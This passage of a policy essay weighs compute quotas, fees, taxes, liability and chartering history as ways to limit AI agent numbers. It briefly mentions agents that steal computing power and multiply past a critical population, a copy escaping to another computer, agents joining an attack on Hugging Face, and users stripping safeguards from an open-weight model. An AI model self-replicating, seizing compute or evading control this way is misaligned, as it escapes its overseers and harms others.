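If each agent needs half as much computing power, the same quota allows twice as many agents. If the computing power needed per agent falls to a third of its previous level each year, an unchanged quota allows three times as many agents after one year and nine times as many after two.

Threefold is an illustrative figure, and the evidence on the actual rate is mixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. A September 2026 report by Epoch put the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023. Prices overstate the change in c, though, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or providers accept lower profits.

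Better chips let more agents run under the same quota on computing power, even if the models stay the same. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times while its computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. Newer chips move data in and out of memory faster and communicate better with one another, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. Each permitted FLOP/s could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The table shows what would happen to a quota that holds 1,000 agents today.

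| Yearly fall in compute per agent | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (better chips, same model) | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,800 |
| 3-fold | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 13-fold (if compute fell as fast as prices) | 13,000 | 169,000 | 2.2 million |

A quota on total computing power would still slow the growth in the number of agents, even as each agent needs less of it. If computing power kept growing 2.6 times a year and each agent needed a third as much each year as the year before, the number of agents could grow about 61-fold in two years without a quota. Freezing total computing power would limit that growth to ninefold.

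The cost of running the most advanced models has gone up, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose by a factor of three to 18 a year on benchmarks, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. A fixed quota could therefore allow fewer of the best agents each year, but more agents of any given ability. That helps if the main fear is a large group of the most capable agents. It doesn't help much against telephone scams, since an agent good enough to run one in 2026 will still be good enough in 2028.

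A government could shrink the quota to match, by two thirds a year in the threefold case. But a hospital that kept the same software on the same chips would lose eight ninths of its allowance in two years. It would probably be fairer to define the quota by the work agents do and measure that work with a standard test like Artificial Analysis's, repeated every year. The office running the test would have to choose which model to use, and owners would benefit from running a more efficient one.

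### What the proposals would limit

Most proposals to limit computing power are about training. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on both training and running AI systems. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, about 50 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

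The running limit is the one that affects the number of agents. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's chips did about 10²⁵ operations a day to run its models in the autumn of 2025, or roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. If the limit covered everything a company ran, OpenAI would have been slightly over it. If it covered the rated capacity of the company's chips, OpenAI would have been over by a factor of nine. A law would have to specify whether it limits actual use or rated capacity. Under a limit on rated capacity, owners could still triple the number of agents by raising utilization from 10% to 30%.

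The number of agents a company could run would also depend on which chips it had. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 50,500 H200s, enough for some 71,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It allows only about 6,700 GB300s at their rated speed in 4-bit arithmetic, but they could serve around 383,000 agents. If the law counted operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300's rating would be lower, so the company could have more of them and the difference in the number of agents would be even larger.

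In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, published a draft treaty with much lower thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a year to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't easily exceed the training limit.

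The same threshold would be easier to avoid when running agents than when training a large model, which requires many chips with fast connections between them. Sixteen H200s could serve about 22 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and many more on a smaller model. Unless governments counted an owner's clusters together, someone could run thousands of agents on small clusters in different buildings. The draft's rules for monitored facilities are mainly meant to prevent training and dangerous research, and the draft doesn't set a maximum number of agents.

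A limit on training alone might temporarily increase the number of running agents. Epoch estimated that 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, with the rest going to training and experiments. If a treaty ended the training, the company could move those chips to agents and run more than twice as many.

In March 2026, Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. This would slow the growth in the number of chips, but owners of existing data centers could still replace their chips with newer ones. Based on the Artificial Analysis test, 100 megawatts of H200s would serve 260,000 agents, while 100 megawatts of GB300s would serve 6.1 million. These figures count only the power that the chips draw, so a real site would need more for cooling and other equipment. In NVIDIA's own measurements, its next system, Vera Rubin, handled up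 to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*).

| Proposal | Limit | Effect on running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, training | 10²⁷ operations | None on models that already exist |
| Aguirre, running | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Direct, but loosens with better chips and models |
| MIRI, training | 10²⁴ operations | None on models that already exist |
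| MIRI, clusters | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Makes large groups visible, sets no maximum |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | No new AI data centers | Slows growth, allows replacement of chips |

### Small models and chips already sold

A quota on computing power is meant to limit the number of agents, but it could increase that number by giving owners a reason to switch to smaller models. By Li and Bye's figures, the same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents if owners moved from the most capable models to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Supporters of a quota could accept this, since each weaker agent is probably less dangerous.

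Some harms also need almost no computing power. The resident who sent his town a thousand letters would have needed about 700,000 tokens, which cost 35 cents at the list price of Claude Haiku 5.5. No quota that allowed ordinary use would have stopped him. A quota works better against harms that grow with the amount of work agents do. The firm that took the translator's clients has to process every page it translates, so a tight enough quota would limit how many pages it could translate.

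Chips already sold are a practical problem for a registry. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which Epoch estimated made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. A registry could record each new chip's serial number at the factory and require sellers to report every change of owner, as many countries do for cars. Finding chips sold before the registry began would take searches, purchase records or an amnesty.

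A registry of new chips alone would miss the chips already in use, but this gap would shrink with time. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips would supply less than a tenth of the total in two years, so the registry would soon cover nearly everything. If a quota succeeded in slowing that growth, however, the unregistered chips would remain a large share for longer.

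Governments seem to have trouble tracking chips even under export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth there through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, about a fifth as many as OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export. Aguirre proposes going further, with chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new permission.

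Such features would have caught some of the smuggled chips, but a chip's location doesn't show how hard it is working or on what, so a quota would also require metering. A cloud company can report each customer's chip-hours without reading anyone's messages. Companies such as Google that run models on their own chips would be reporting on themselves, and someone would have to audit them. Chip-hours also don't distinguish agents from other uses. According to Epoch, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and a general quota would also restrict search engines, medical research and ordinary chatbots. A quota on agents alone would require identifying which work was done by agents, and therefore defining an agent.

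None of these checks would cover an open-weight model running on a home computer, though a few agents running there use so little computing power that a quota might reasonably ignore them.

### Who would get the quota

If a government gave out quotas according to present use, it would preserve the advantage of whoever bought chips first. If it sold quotas, the richest companies would buy the most. Quotas could instead be divided equally among people. Based on Li and Bye's estimate of the agents that could run on chips shipped through 2027, an equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each person roughly 40 minutes to three and a half hours a week of a top model, or about 39 hours a week of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

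Few people could do much with 40 minutes, so many would want to sell or lend their shares. If they were allowed to sell, the shares would move back toward the companies with the most money, though the sellers would be paid. A ban on selling would prevent this but leave many shares unused, unless people could pool them through a cooperative, a union or a town.

Dividing computing power between countries would be harder, because neither of the two leading countries has reason to accept a rule that favors the other. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center in the United States. China would object to a quota based on present holdings. Equal shares per person would give China about four times as much as the United States, which American negotiators would be very unlikely to accept.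 MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this dispute by giving every country the same training limit, but this doesn't settle how many agents each country may run.

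## Charging for agents instead of capping them

A fee would spare governments from dividing computing power among people or countries, because anyone willing to pay could have more. Its supporters would accept large numbers of agents if owners paid for the harm their agents do to others. They argue that the owner of a cheap agent pays for chips and electricity but not for this harm, so he runs some agents that do more damage than they are worth. Suppose each agent does $2 of harm a day. If the law charged the owner that amount, he would keep an agent that earns him $5 a day and shut down one that earns $1, and he can tell them apart much better than an official can.

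Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea about a century ago. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list harms that AI imposes on others, including environmental pressure on the places that host it, the displacement of workers and artists, and risks from the rapid development of advanced models. They also argue that an AI tax can have purposes other than correcting these harms. Most of the AI taxes proposed in Congress are meant largely to raise money.

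A fee has to be based on something countable. A fee per agent has the same weakness as a cap, since the travel company that rebooked its passengers could report 801 agents or one. A fee on tokens is harder to avoid by rearranging the work, and AI companies already meter tokens for billing. But tokens are a poor measure of harm. David Friedman, as summarized in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, points out that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis. Providers also split text into tokens differently. Mandarin can take two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many, so a flat charge per token would cost some users far more for the same message.

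### When a price works better than a limit

If a government knew exactly what agents were worth to their owners and how much harm they did, it could reach the same number of agents with a fee or a cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the government lacks this information. Either can lead to the wrong number of agents, but under a cap the number is certain in advance.

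Weitzman's model concerns a good such as clean air, which costs something to produce and benefits the public. For agents, the equivalent good is restraint, meaning agents that owners choose not to run. The advantage of a price over a quantity limit is approximately

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

A positive Δ favors the fee and a negative one favors the cap. C″ is how quickly the cost of giving up one more agent rises as owners give up increasingly useful ones. B″ is how quickly the benefit of giving up one more agent changes. It is zero if every agent does the same harm, and strongly negative if each additional agent does much more harm than the last. σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of restraint, so choosing the wrong instrument does more damage when that error is larger.

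Suppose a city expects owners to run 8,000 agents if it charges $8 a day for each, and it could instead cap the number at 8,000. Owners run their most useful agents first, so each additional thousand is worth $1 a day less per agent. Running costs are equally likely to be $2 a day per agent lower or higher than the city forecast. Under the fee, owners run 10,000 agents if costs are lower and 6,000 if they are higher, while under the cap they run 8,000 in either case.

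If every agent does $8 of harm a day, the fee leads to the right number of agents whether costs rise or fall. The cap costs the city $2,000 a day on average, because it blocks 2,000 worthwhile agents when costs fall and allows 2,000 that do more harm than they are worth when costs rise. But the fee does worse than the cap by $4,000 a day if the harm from one more agent is $8 when there are 8,000 agents and rises by $3 with each further thousand. This is because the 2,000 additional agents that start when costs fall do up to $14 of harm each. In this example, the fee and the cap do equally well when the harm from one more agent rises by $1 per thousand agents, as fast as the agents' value falls.

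Weitzman's example of a steep change is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. The critical population in Crawley and Tanaka's model, above which a group of agents multiplies, would be a similar threshold. If the number of cooperating agents must stay below it, a fee is a bad way to limit them, because an unexpected drop in running costs could push the group over. Job loss probably rises more gradually. If firms already run 50,000 translation agents, one more does about as much harm to translators as the one before, which favors a fee.

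The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Crawley and Tanaka's fits leave the critical size uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, so the expected harm rises slowly over a wide range instead of jumping at one point. The harm from job loss, though, could rise faster as more people lose work. A town where one worker in twenty is unemployed may be able to find jobs for another hundred people when a town where one in four is unemployed could not.

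Uncertainty about how much harm agents do doesn't by itself favor a fee or a cap, because in Weitzman's formula an error about harm affects both equally. This changes if that error is correlated with the government's error about how much agents are worth to their owners. Better models probably make agents both more valuable to their owners and more harmful to others, and a fee then lets the number of agents rise when it should fall. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation favors a cap.

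A fee can work better when it covers many different owners. If a thousand owners face unrelated surprises, some will run more agents than expected and others fewer, so the total stays close to the plan and the agents go to the owners who value them most. With AI agents, these surprises cancel out less, because owners rent from the same few AI companies and a price cut reaches nearly all of them in the same week.

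*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that when harm crosses borders, comparing the slopes of marginal costs and marginal benefits still determines whether a price or a cap is best for each government, as long as the governments' uncertainties are independent. With AI agents, those uncertainties are mostly not independent.

Weitzman assumes that a government cannot change its decision for a while. A government that could reset the fee every week would quickly correct its mistakes. A government could also charge more as the number of agents rises, for example $2 each for the first million and $50 each after that, which would act almost like a cap.

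### A fee when running costs fall

An agent that brings in $5 a day and costs $4 to run leaves its owner $1. A $2 daily fee turns that into a loss, so he shuts it down. If the running cost falls to $0.50, he keeps $2.50 a day after paying the same fee. A percentage tax on the running cost would deter him even less, because the tax shrinks with the cost.

| Running cost per day | Owner's gain with no charge | Owner's gain after a $2 fee | What a 3% tax would take |
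|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | 12 cents |
| $2.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | 6 cents |
| $0.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 | 1.5 cents |

At the lowest running cost, the fee would have to exceed $4.50 to stop the agent. But if the agent really does $2 of harm a day, it is now worth running, and a supporter of fees would say the fee has done its job. The result is a failure only for someone who wanted to limit the number of agents, perhaps because of a threshold.

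The example also leaves out competition. Once everyone can run such an agent for $0.50, owners will undercut one another and the work will no longer bring in $5. Its price will settle near the running cost plus the fee, or $2.50. That is five times what the work would cost without the fee, so customers will buy less of it. A flat fee therefore still limits use after costs fall, although it no longer stops an agent whose customer will pay the higher price.

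A $2 fee won't do much for workers whose wages are far above the cost of an agent. At nine cents an hour, an agent that translates for eight hours costs 72 cents, or $2.72 with the fee. A translator who charges $200 a day can't match either price. To keep her competitive, the fee would have to be about $199, and more if the agent translates faster than she does.

### What economists recommend

Economists have studied taxes on robots for longer than taxes on agents, and the taxes they recommend are mostly small or temporary. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020) model a US economy in which automation gets steadily cheaper, young people choose their skills, and older routine workers can't change occupations. Under the current tax system, cheaper automation can cause a massive rise in inequality. They find it best to tax robots to support the older workers' wages and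 to end the tax when the last of them retires, since younger workers have had the chance to learn other skills.

That result depends on young people having other work to train for. If AI agents can also do most non-routine work, young people have no obvious alternative. A tax might not help them either, because a robot tax raises the pay of people who still do part of the work and does nothing for wages in an occupation where nobody is left.

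Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive formulas for the best tax from evidence on how new technology changes the distribution of wages. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax under current US income taxes is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning said they had thought it might be large. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may shrink as automation deepens and inequality grows, because the tax is justified by the effect of one more robot on wages, which can fade even as the total damage grows.

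An agent has no purchase price, so the closest equivalent to a robot tax is a tax on the agent's running costs. The top rate would add about two cents to the $0.58 it costs to run Claude Opus 5.5 for an hour. But these rates are based on evidence from industrial robots, which cost tens of thousands of dollars and can't copy themselves, so the rates may be too low for agents.

The case for a larger correction is that the US taxes labor much more heavily than machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates an effective tax of more than 25% on labor and, after the 2017 tax cuts, about 5% on equipment and software. This gap can lead a firm to automate a job that a person does slightly better. In the paper's model, moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%, mainly through lower taxes on labor and higher taxes on capital.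 *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) draws on this work to argue that if AI shifts income from wages to capital, government revenue will fall even as the economy grows. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could replace that revenue. They recommend taxing consumption in the first of two stages, when AI does more and more of the work but people still consume what it produces. A token tax fits this stage only if it falls on final users, as a sales tax does, because taxing the tokens, chips or robots that businesses use would discourage investment and leave less output to share. A tax on final users would apply to a person chatting with an assistant at home but exempt a firm that replaced its translator with AI, so it would hardly affect the number of agents that companies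 run.

In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so little of it reaches people as consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's position to that of someone harvesting a growing tree. Their simplest model gives the best yearly tax on AI-owned capital as

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people put on consumption next year compared with this year. With β at 0.96, the tax is 4%, and $100 trillion of AI-owned capital would pay people $4 trillion a year. If people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, and the capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, the best rate is about 11%. This tax would reach an economy run by a single system as easily as one run by a billion agents, since it counts only capital.

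Korinek and Lockwood focus on revenue and largely leave aside taxes meant to change behavior. They cite work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that a tax on machines that replace workers can push inventors toward machines that help workers. Such a tax is useful only when other ways of redistributing income are costly, and it stops working when labor has lost most of its value, so a tax meant to slow displacement would have to come early.

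### Taxes before Congress

The United States has no federal tax on agents, tokens or robots. *34 Ways to Tax AI* covers local, state and federal options, including taxes on data centers, chips, tokens, layoffs and robots. None of its headings is a fee per agent, although a legislature could write a robot tax as a per-agent fee. The proposals avoid ordinary profit taxes partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

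The most specific token tax proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Rep. Greg Casar introduced on August 6 with Reps. Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The House referred it to two committees. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would owe the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level.

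For a company that sells tokens at the market price, 3% of revenue is always the larger amount. The token measure would matter only if the company charged less than two thirds of what its tokens were worth, as it might with free accounts or cheap subscriptions. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, says the tax is a share of the tokens' market value. Taxing market value avoids Friedman's complaint about languages, but the tax per token falls whenever tokens get cheaper.

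In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar argued that a tax should both slow job loss and pay for a jobs program. At these rates it would mainly pay for the program. Three percent of a 72-cent working day is about two cents, too little to change any employer's mind about the translator. Higher unemployment would raise the rate, but closing the gap that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo describe would take a tax much larger than that. The tax makes more sense as a way to raise money. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that it will raise little if the predictions of mass unemployment are wrong.

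Open-weight models have no seller to tax, so the bill would make the company that deploys one pay if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. An official would have to establish why the company adopted the model, and a new firm that never hired anyone has no workforce costs to reduce.

Other proposals would tax AI companies and data centers rather than agents:

- In 2025, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed an excise tax on automating technology and an end to full deductions for equipment, according to the Tax Foundation. He has since turned to ownership. Under the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares that left the government with half of each company.
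- Sen. Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centers, partly to help displaced workers. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers like him are choosing a tax before saying what it is for.
- Sen. Mark Kelly's legislation, the subject of Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), would use taxes on technology companies to respond to job losses.

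Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubts that anyone can define what such taxes would cover. "What counts as one robot?" he asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

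Some governments already tax the computing behind AI. Chicago taxes cloud computing and Virginia charges for the power that data centers use, according to *抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese overview of the American debate. President Trump opposes restrictions on AI, so a federal tax is unlikely while he is in office.

### New York's taxi permits

When a government caps the number of agents, the profit from their scarcity goes to the permit owners. Suppose it issues a million permits, and each agent brings in $5 a day and costs $4 to run. A permit is then worth $1 a day to its owner. If running costs fall to $0.50, the permit is worth $4.50 a day, or about $1,640 a year, because the cap keeps out competitors who would otherwise push down the price of the agents' work. The permit owners keep all the savings from the cheaper technology. A fee would direct part of that money to the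 public.

New York tried this with taxis. A 1937 law limited the number of cabs that could pick up passengers on the street and required each to have a metal plate called a medallion, which the owner could sell. The city had just under 12,000 medallions for about half a century. A medallion cost $10 at the start and more than $1 million by 2014. The gains went to early owners, lenders, and the city, which sold new medallions and taxed private sales. Most drivers owned no medallion and leased a cab by the shift, so the scarcity raised their costs along with the fares they collected. Others borrowed heavily to buy a medallion.

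Newcomers got around the cap by offering rides that the law counted differently. Car services that took bookings by telephone needed no medallion, and many of their drivers illegally picked up passengers on the street in neighborhoods that yellow cabs avoided. Uber arrived in 2011 and used the same legal category. A ride booked by app arrived almost as quickly as a hailed cab, and by 2018 the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles. Medallions lost most of their value, and many drivers who had bought near the peak couldn't repay their loans. In 2021, after some of them went on hunger strike, the city agreed to a plan that cut many of the loans to $170,000.

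In August 2018, the city council stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licenses, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars. This cap held much better than the old one because it covered the app companies' cars and every car needed a visible plate. It also created a new group of permit owners, since people licensed before the cap could rent their cars to new drivers, often for several hundred dollars a week. When the city reopened licensing for electric cars in 2023, thousands of people applied within weeks.

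The cap probably wasn't the main reason drivers' pay rose after 2018. In February 2019, the city began requiring the large app companies to pay drivers at least $17.22 an hour after expenses. A study for the city by the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich had found that about 85% of drivers earned less than that. The formula made companies pay more when drivers spent a lot of time waiting. Lyft and Uber responded by locking some drivers out of their apps when demand was low, so the pay rule also limited the number of cars at work.

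Taxis are well suited to a cap, since streets have limited room and an inspector can see a license plate. An agent permit would be easier to avoid, because owners could offer a service that the law doesn't call an agent, as Uber did with taxis. As with quotas on computing power, giving permits to current owners would enrich them, but an annual auction would keep most of the value for the public.

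Trading moves permits to the owners who will pay most for them, and economists usually count this as an advantage over fixed allowances. Williams, in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, finds that trading can lose this advantage when the regulated things aren't close substitutes. If their harms are independent of one another, trading is never the best instrument. Agents fit that description in some respects. If a permit passed from a firm sorting invoices to one making sales calls, the number of agents would stay the same, but households would get more calls and nobody would benefit from the loss of the invoice agent. Separate limits for different uses would prevent this, but officials would have to sort agents by what they do.

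New York also charges a fee on the same vehicles. Since February 2019, passengers have paid a state surcharge of $2.75 on most app rides that enter Manhattan south of 96th Street, and $2.50 on yellow cab rides. The surcharge does not limit the number of cars, and the money goes to public transport instead of to the owners of plates.

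## Letting anyone create agents, and the precedent of the business corporation

A government could let people create as many agents as they like and hold them responsible for what the agents do, instead of selling permits or charging fees to influence the number of agents. The law already treats hiring this way. A firm can hire ten thousand drivers without asking permission, but it has to pay if one of them runs somebody over.

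People who favor this approach argue that the number of agents is a poor guide to the harm they do. A cap of 100 would have slowed the travel company down on the day its agents were most useful, and a fraudster could easily stay under it. A law against fraud applies to the fraudster however many agents he runs, and it doesn't restrict the travel company. Arbel and colleagues, who want AIs to bear some responsibility, cite an opposing paper in which Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already restrain much of what a badly behaved agent could do, and that responsibility should stay with people and companies.

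### What a copy costs its maker

Supporters of limits worry that agents will multiply without end. One reply is that an agent pursuing any goal needs resources such as money, electricity or a license to trade, and above all compute. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis. They compare a copy of a model's weights that nobody is running to DNA in a test tube. Running the copy uses money that its maker could have spent on something else.

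Suppose an agent has $925 to spend, and each instance costs about nine cents an hour. The agent could run one instance for nearly 14 months or ten thousand for an hour, and either way it gets about 10,000 hours of work. Running more copies gets the work done sooner but doesn't give the agent more money.

An agent may also have its own reasons not to share its money with copies. A copy is an ally if the agent just wants the user to get help from somebody, but a competitor for the same budget if the agent wants to be the one who helps.

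Arbel and colleagues use the thesis mainly to argue that the law can constrain agents. They reply to writers on AI safety such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, who had treated an agent's tendency to gather resources as a danger, that an agent that depends on property can lose it in a lawsuit. A copy that escaped to another computer would have no money of its own, and a company selling compute would rather deal with a customer it can sue.

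The thesis is less useful for predicting whether the number of agents will stay within bounds. Running costs limit how many copies a given budget can support, but budgets grow. A copy that earns a dollar a day more than it costs can soon pay for another, so copying continues until no remaining work would cover a copy's costs. If running costs fell to a tenth, the same $925 would buy 100,000 hours. And an agent that steals computing power, like those in Crawley and Tanaka's model, pays nothing for its copies. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that scarcity will keep numbers low, and they want registration to be compulsory.

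### Liability and law-abiding agents

If anyone may create agents, something else has to discourage harm, and the usual proposal is liability. When an agent injures someone, a court makes its owner pay. This is in effect a fee that the court sets once it knows the harm, so no official has to estimate it in advance. An owner of ten thousand careful agents can expect far fewer lawsuits than an owner of ten thousand careless ones.

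Liability works only if the owner can pay. Suppose he puts $5,000 into a company whose agents cause $2 million of damage. If his liability is limited, the victims share $5,000. Courts can sometimes make him pay from his other assets. Arbel and colleagues think judges should do this readily with AI-run companies, because new ones are easy to set up, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

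No owner could pay for the worst disasters, though. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues cite, has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe leaves no one to sue.

Liability also does little when the owner couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm. One answer, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is for developers to design agents that obey a broad set of laws even when their owners order otherwise, as an honest employee would. An agent that refused to break into computers would not have joined July's attack on Hugging Face, however many other agents took part.

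Developers can't yet make agents that reliable, and owners can undo the training of an open-weight model. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of an OpenAI model from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

Neither liability nor law-abiding agents would have helped the translator, since the firm that took her clients did nothing illegal. Defenders of free creation can propose taxes and payments to people who lose work. Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxing AI-run companies might do less damage than taxing wages. People may work less when a tax cuts their pay, but an AI may have no clear sense of leisure to choose over work.

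### Charters by act of the legislature

Governments have already had to decide whether anyone may create one new kind of actor, the business corporation. A corporation can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its shareholders usually risk only what they invested. In the early United States, people who wanted one had to persuade a state legislature to pass a law, called a special charter, creating it.

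Legislators often gave charters to their allies. *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017) describes this practice in New York banking. The Bank of New York, which Alexander Hamilton founded, received its charter in 1791 and gave his Federalist Party a monopoly on banking in the state. Aaron Burr, a political rival, broke the monopoly in 1799 by using a loophole in a waterworks charter to open a bank. Martin Van Buren's faction later used its control of bank charters to dominate state politics for about 25 years. During the boom of the 1830s, the legislature received around 70 petitions for banks a year and approved about a tenth of them.

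The faction lost power after the financial panic of 1837. In 1838 its opponents passed a "free banking" law that let anyone start a bank if they backed its notes with government bonds. The number of banks grew dramatically, and fewer of them failed. This is good evidence for regulating conduct instead of numbers, because the state stopped choosing who could have a bank and set a rule that every bank had to follow. But the rule has to be a good one, since Michigan had opened banking a year earlier with weaker requirements, and nearly all of its new banks soon failed.

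### Forming a company by filing papers

New York had made incorporation easier for manufacturers much earlier. After a trade embargo in 1807 cut off imports, demand for charters rose, and the state granted 25 to manufacturing companies in 1809 and 1810, compared with three in all the years before. In 1811 it passed a general incorporation law that let founders create a company by filing a certificate. According to *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017), the company had to work in one of the listed industries, and its directors had to live in the state. It could have at most $100,000 in capital and exist for at most twenty years.

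Other states followed slowly. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois passed similar laws between 1812 and 1824 and later repealed them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* offers the explanation that legislatures used these early laws to promote particular industries and saw no reason to open incorporation to everyone. The terms of these laws varied widely.

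| Year | State | Main terms of its general law |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | New York | Listed industries, up to $100,000 in capital, 20 years |
| 1836 | Pennsylvania | Iron makers only, at least $100,000 in capital, governor could refuse |
| 1837 | Connecticut | No list of industries, no limit on lifetime |
| 1847 | Iowa | No limit on capital, 20 years |
| 1849 | Wisconsin | Shareholders liable for the company's debts, one vote each |
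| 1875 | New Jersey | No limit on capital, any type of business |

Andrew Jackson's Democrats controlled the legislatures of both Iowa and Wisconsin and distrusted corporate privilege, but the two states responded in opposite ways. Iowa made companies so easy to form, even for one person, that having one would no longer be a privilege. Wisconsin imposed terms that Hilt calls almost punitive, then dropped them in 1858. People who fear that a few companies will control most AI agents have a similar choice between spreading agents widely and restricting everyone.

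Some of the general incorporation laws weren't open to everyone. Georgia's applied to "free white citizens", Maryland's barred free Black people, and Mississippi's let the governor refuse anyone at his discretion. Officials who license agents could misuse that kind of discretion too.

Strict general laws also left room for favoritism. Fewer than a dozen companies incorporated under Pennsylvania's 1849 law for manufacturers in its first five years, because firms could get better terms by petitioning the legislature. In 1855 alone, according to Lamoreaux and Novak, the legislature passed 196 acts creating or amending the charters of individual businesses. Frustration with these special charters led many states to ban them in their constitutions.

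By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organized territories had a general incorporation law for manufacturers. Butler (1985) describes the corporate charter as changing from an exclusive privilege to one available to all by the end of the century. Britain opened incorporation later than New York. Its Bubble Act of 1720 had required companies to get a charter before raising money from the public. Parliament let companies form by registration from 1844 and gave their shareholders limited liability in 1855.

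The older system of special charters had not kept the number of companies especially low. *Corporation formation in the antebellum United States in comparative context* (Sylla and Wright, 2013) counts 22,419 businesses that American states chartered by special act between 1790 and 1860. General laws had added only about 4,000 companies by then, according to the Systemic Justice Project's *From the Public Charter to Private Power*. The United States had more corporations than Britain, France or Prussia, in total and per person. Hilt finds that states that still had no general law in 1860 had granted about 12 charters for every 10,000 people by 1840, compared with 5 in the other states.

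Requiring permission therefore affected who got a company more than how many companies there were. The large increase came afterward. Lamoreaux and Novak put the number of business corporations at about 300,000 in the 1910s and 4.5 million a century later, when there was one for every seventy Americans.

### How New Jersey and Delaware won the charters

Most general laws still limited what a company could do. New Jersey found it could raise revenue by dropping the limits. Its 1875 law set no ceiling on capital, and in 1888 and 1889 the state let companies own shares in other companies, which most states prohibited. Until then, a firm that wanted to take over another usually had to persuade the other firm's shareholders to dissolve it and sell its assets. New Jersey taxed companies on their authorized capital, so its revenue rose sharply when large firms from elsewhere moved their legal homes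 there.

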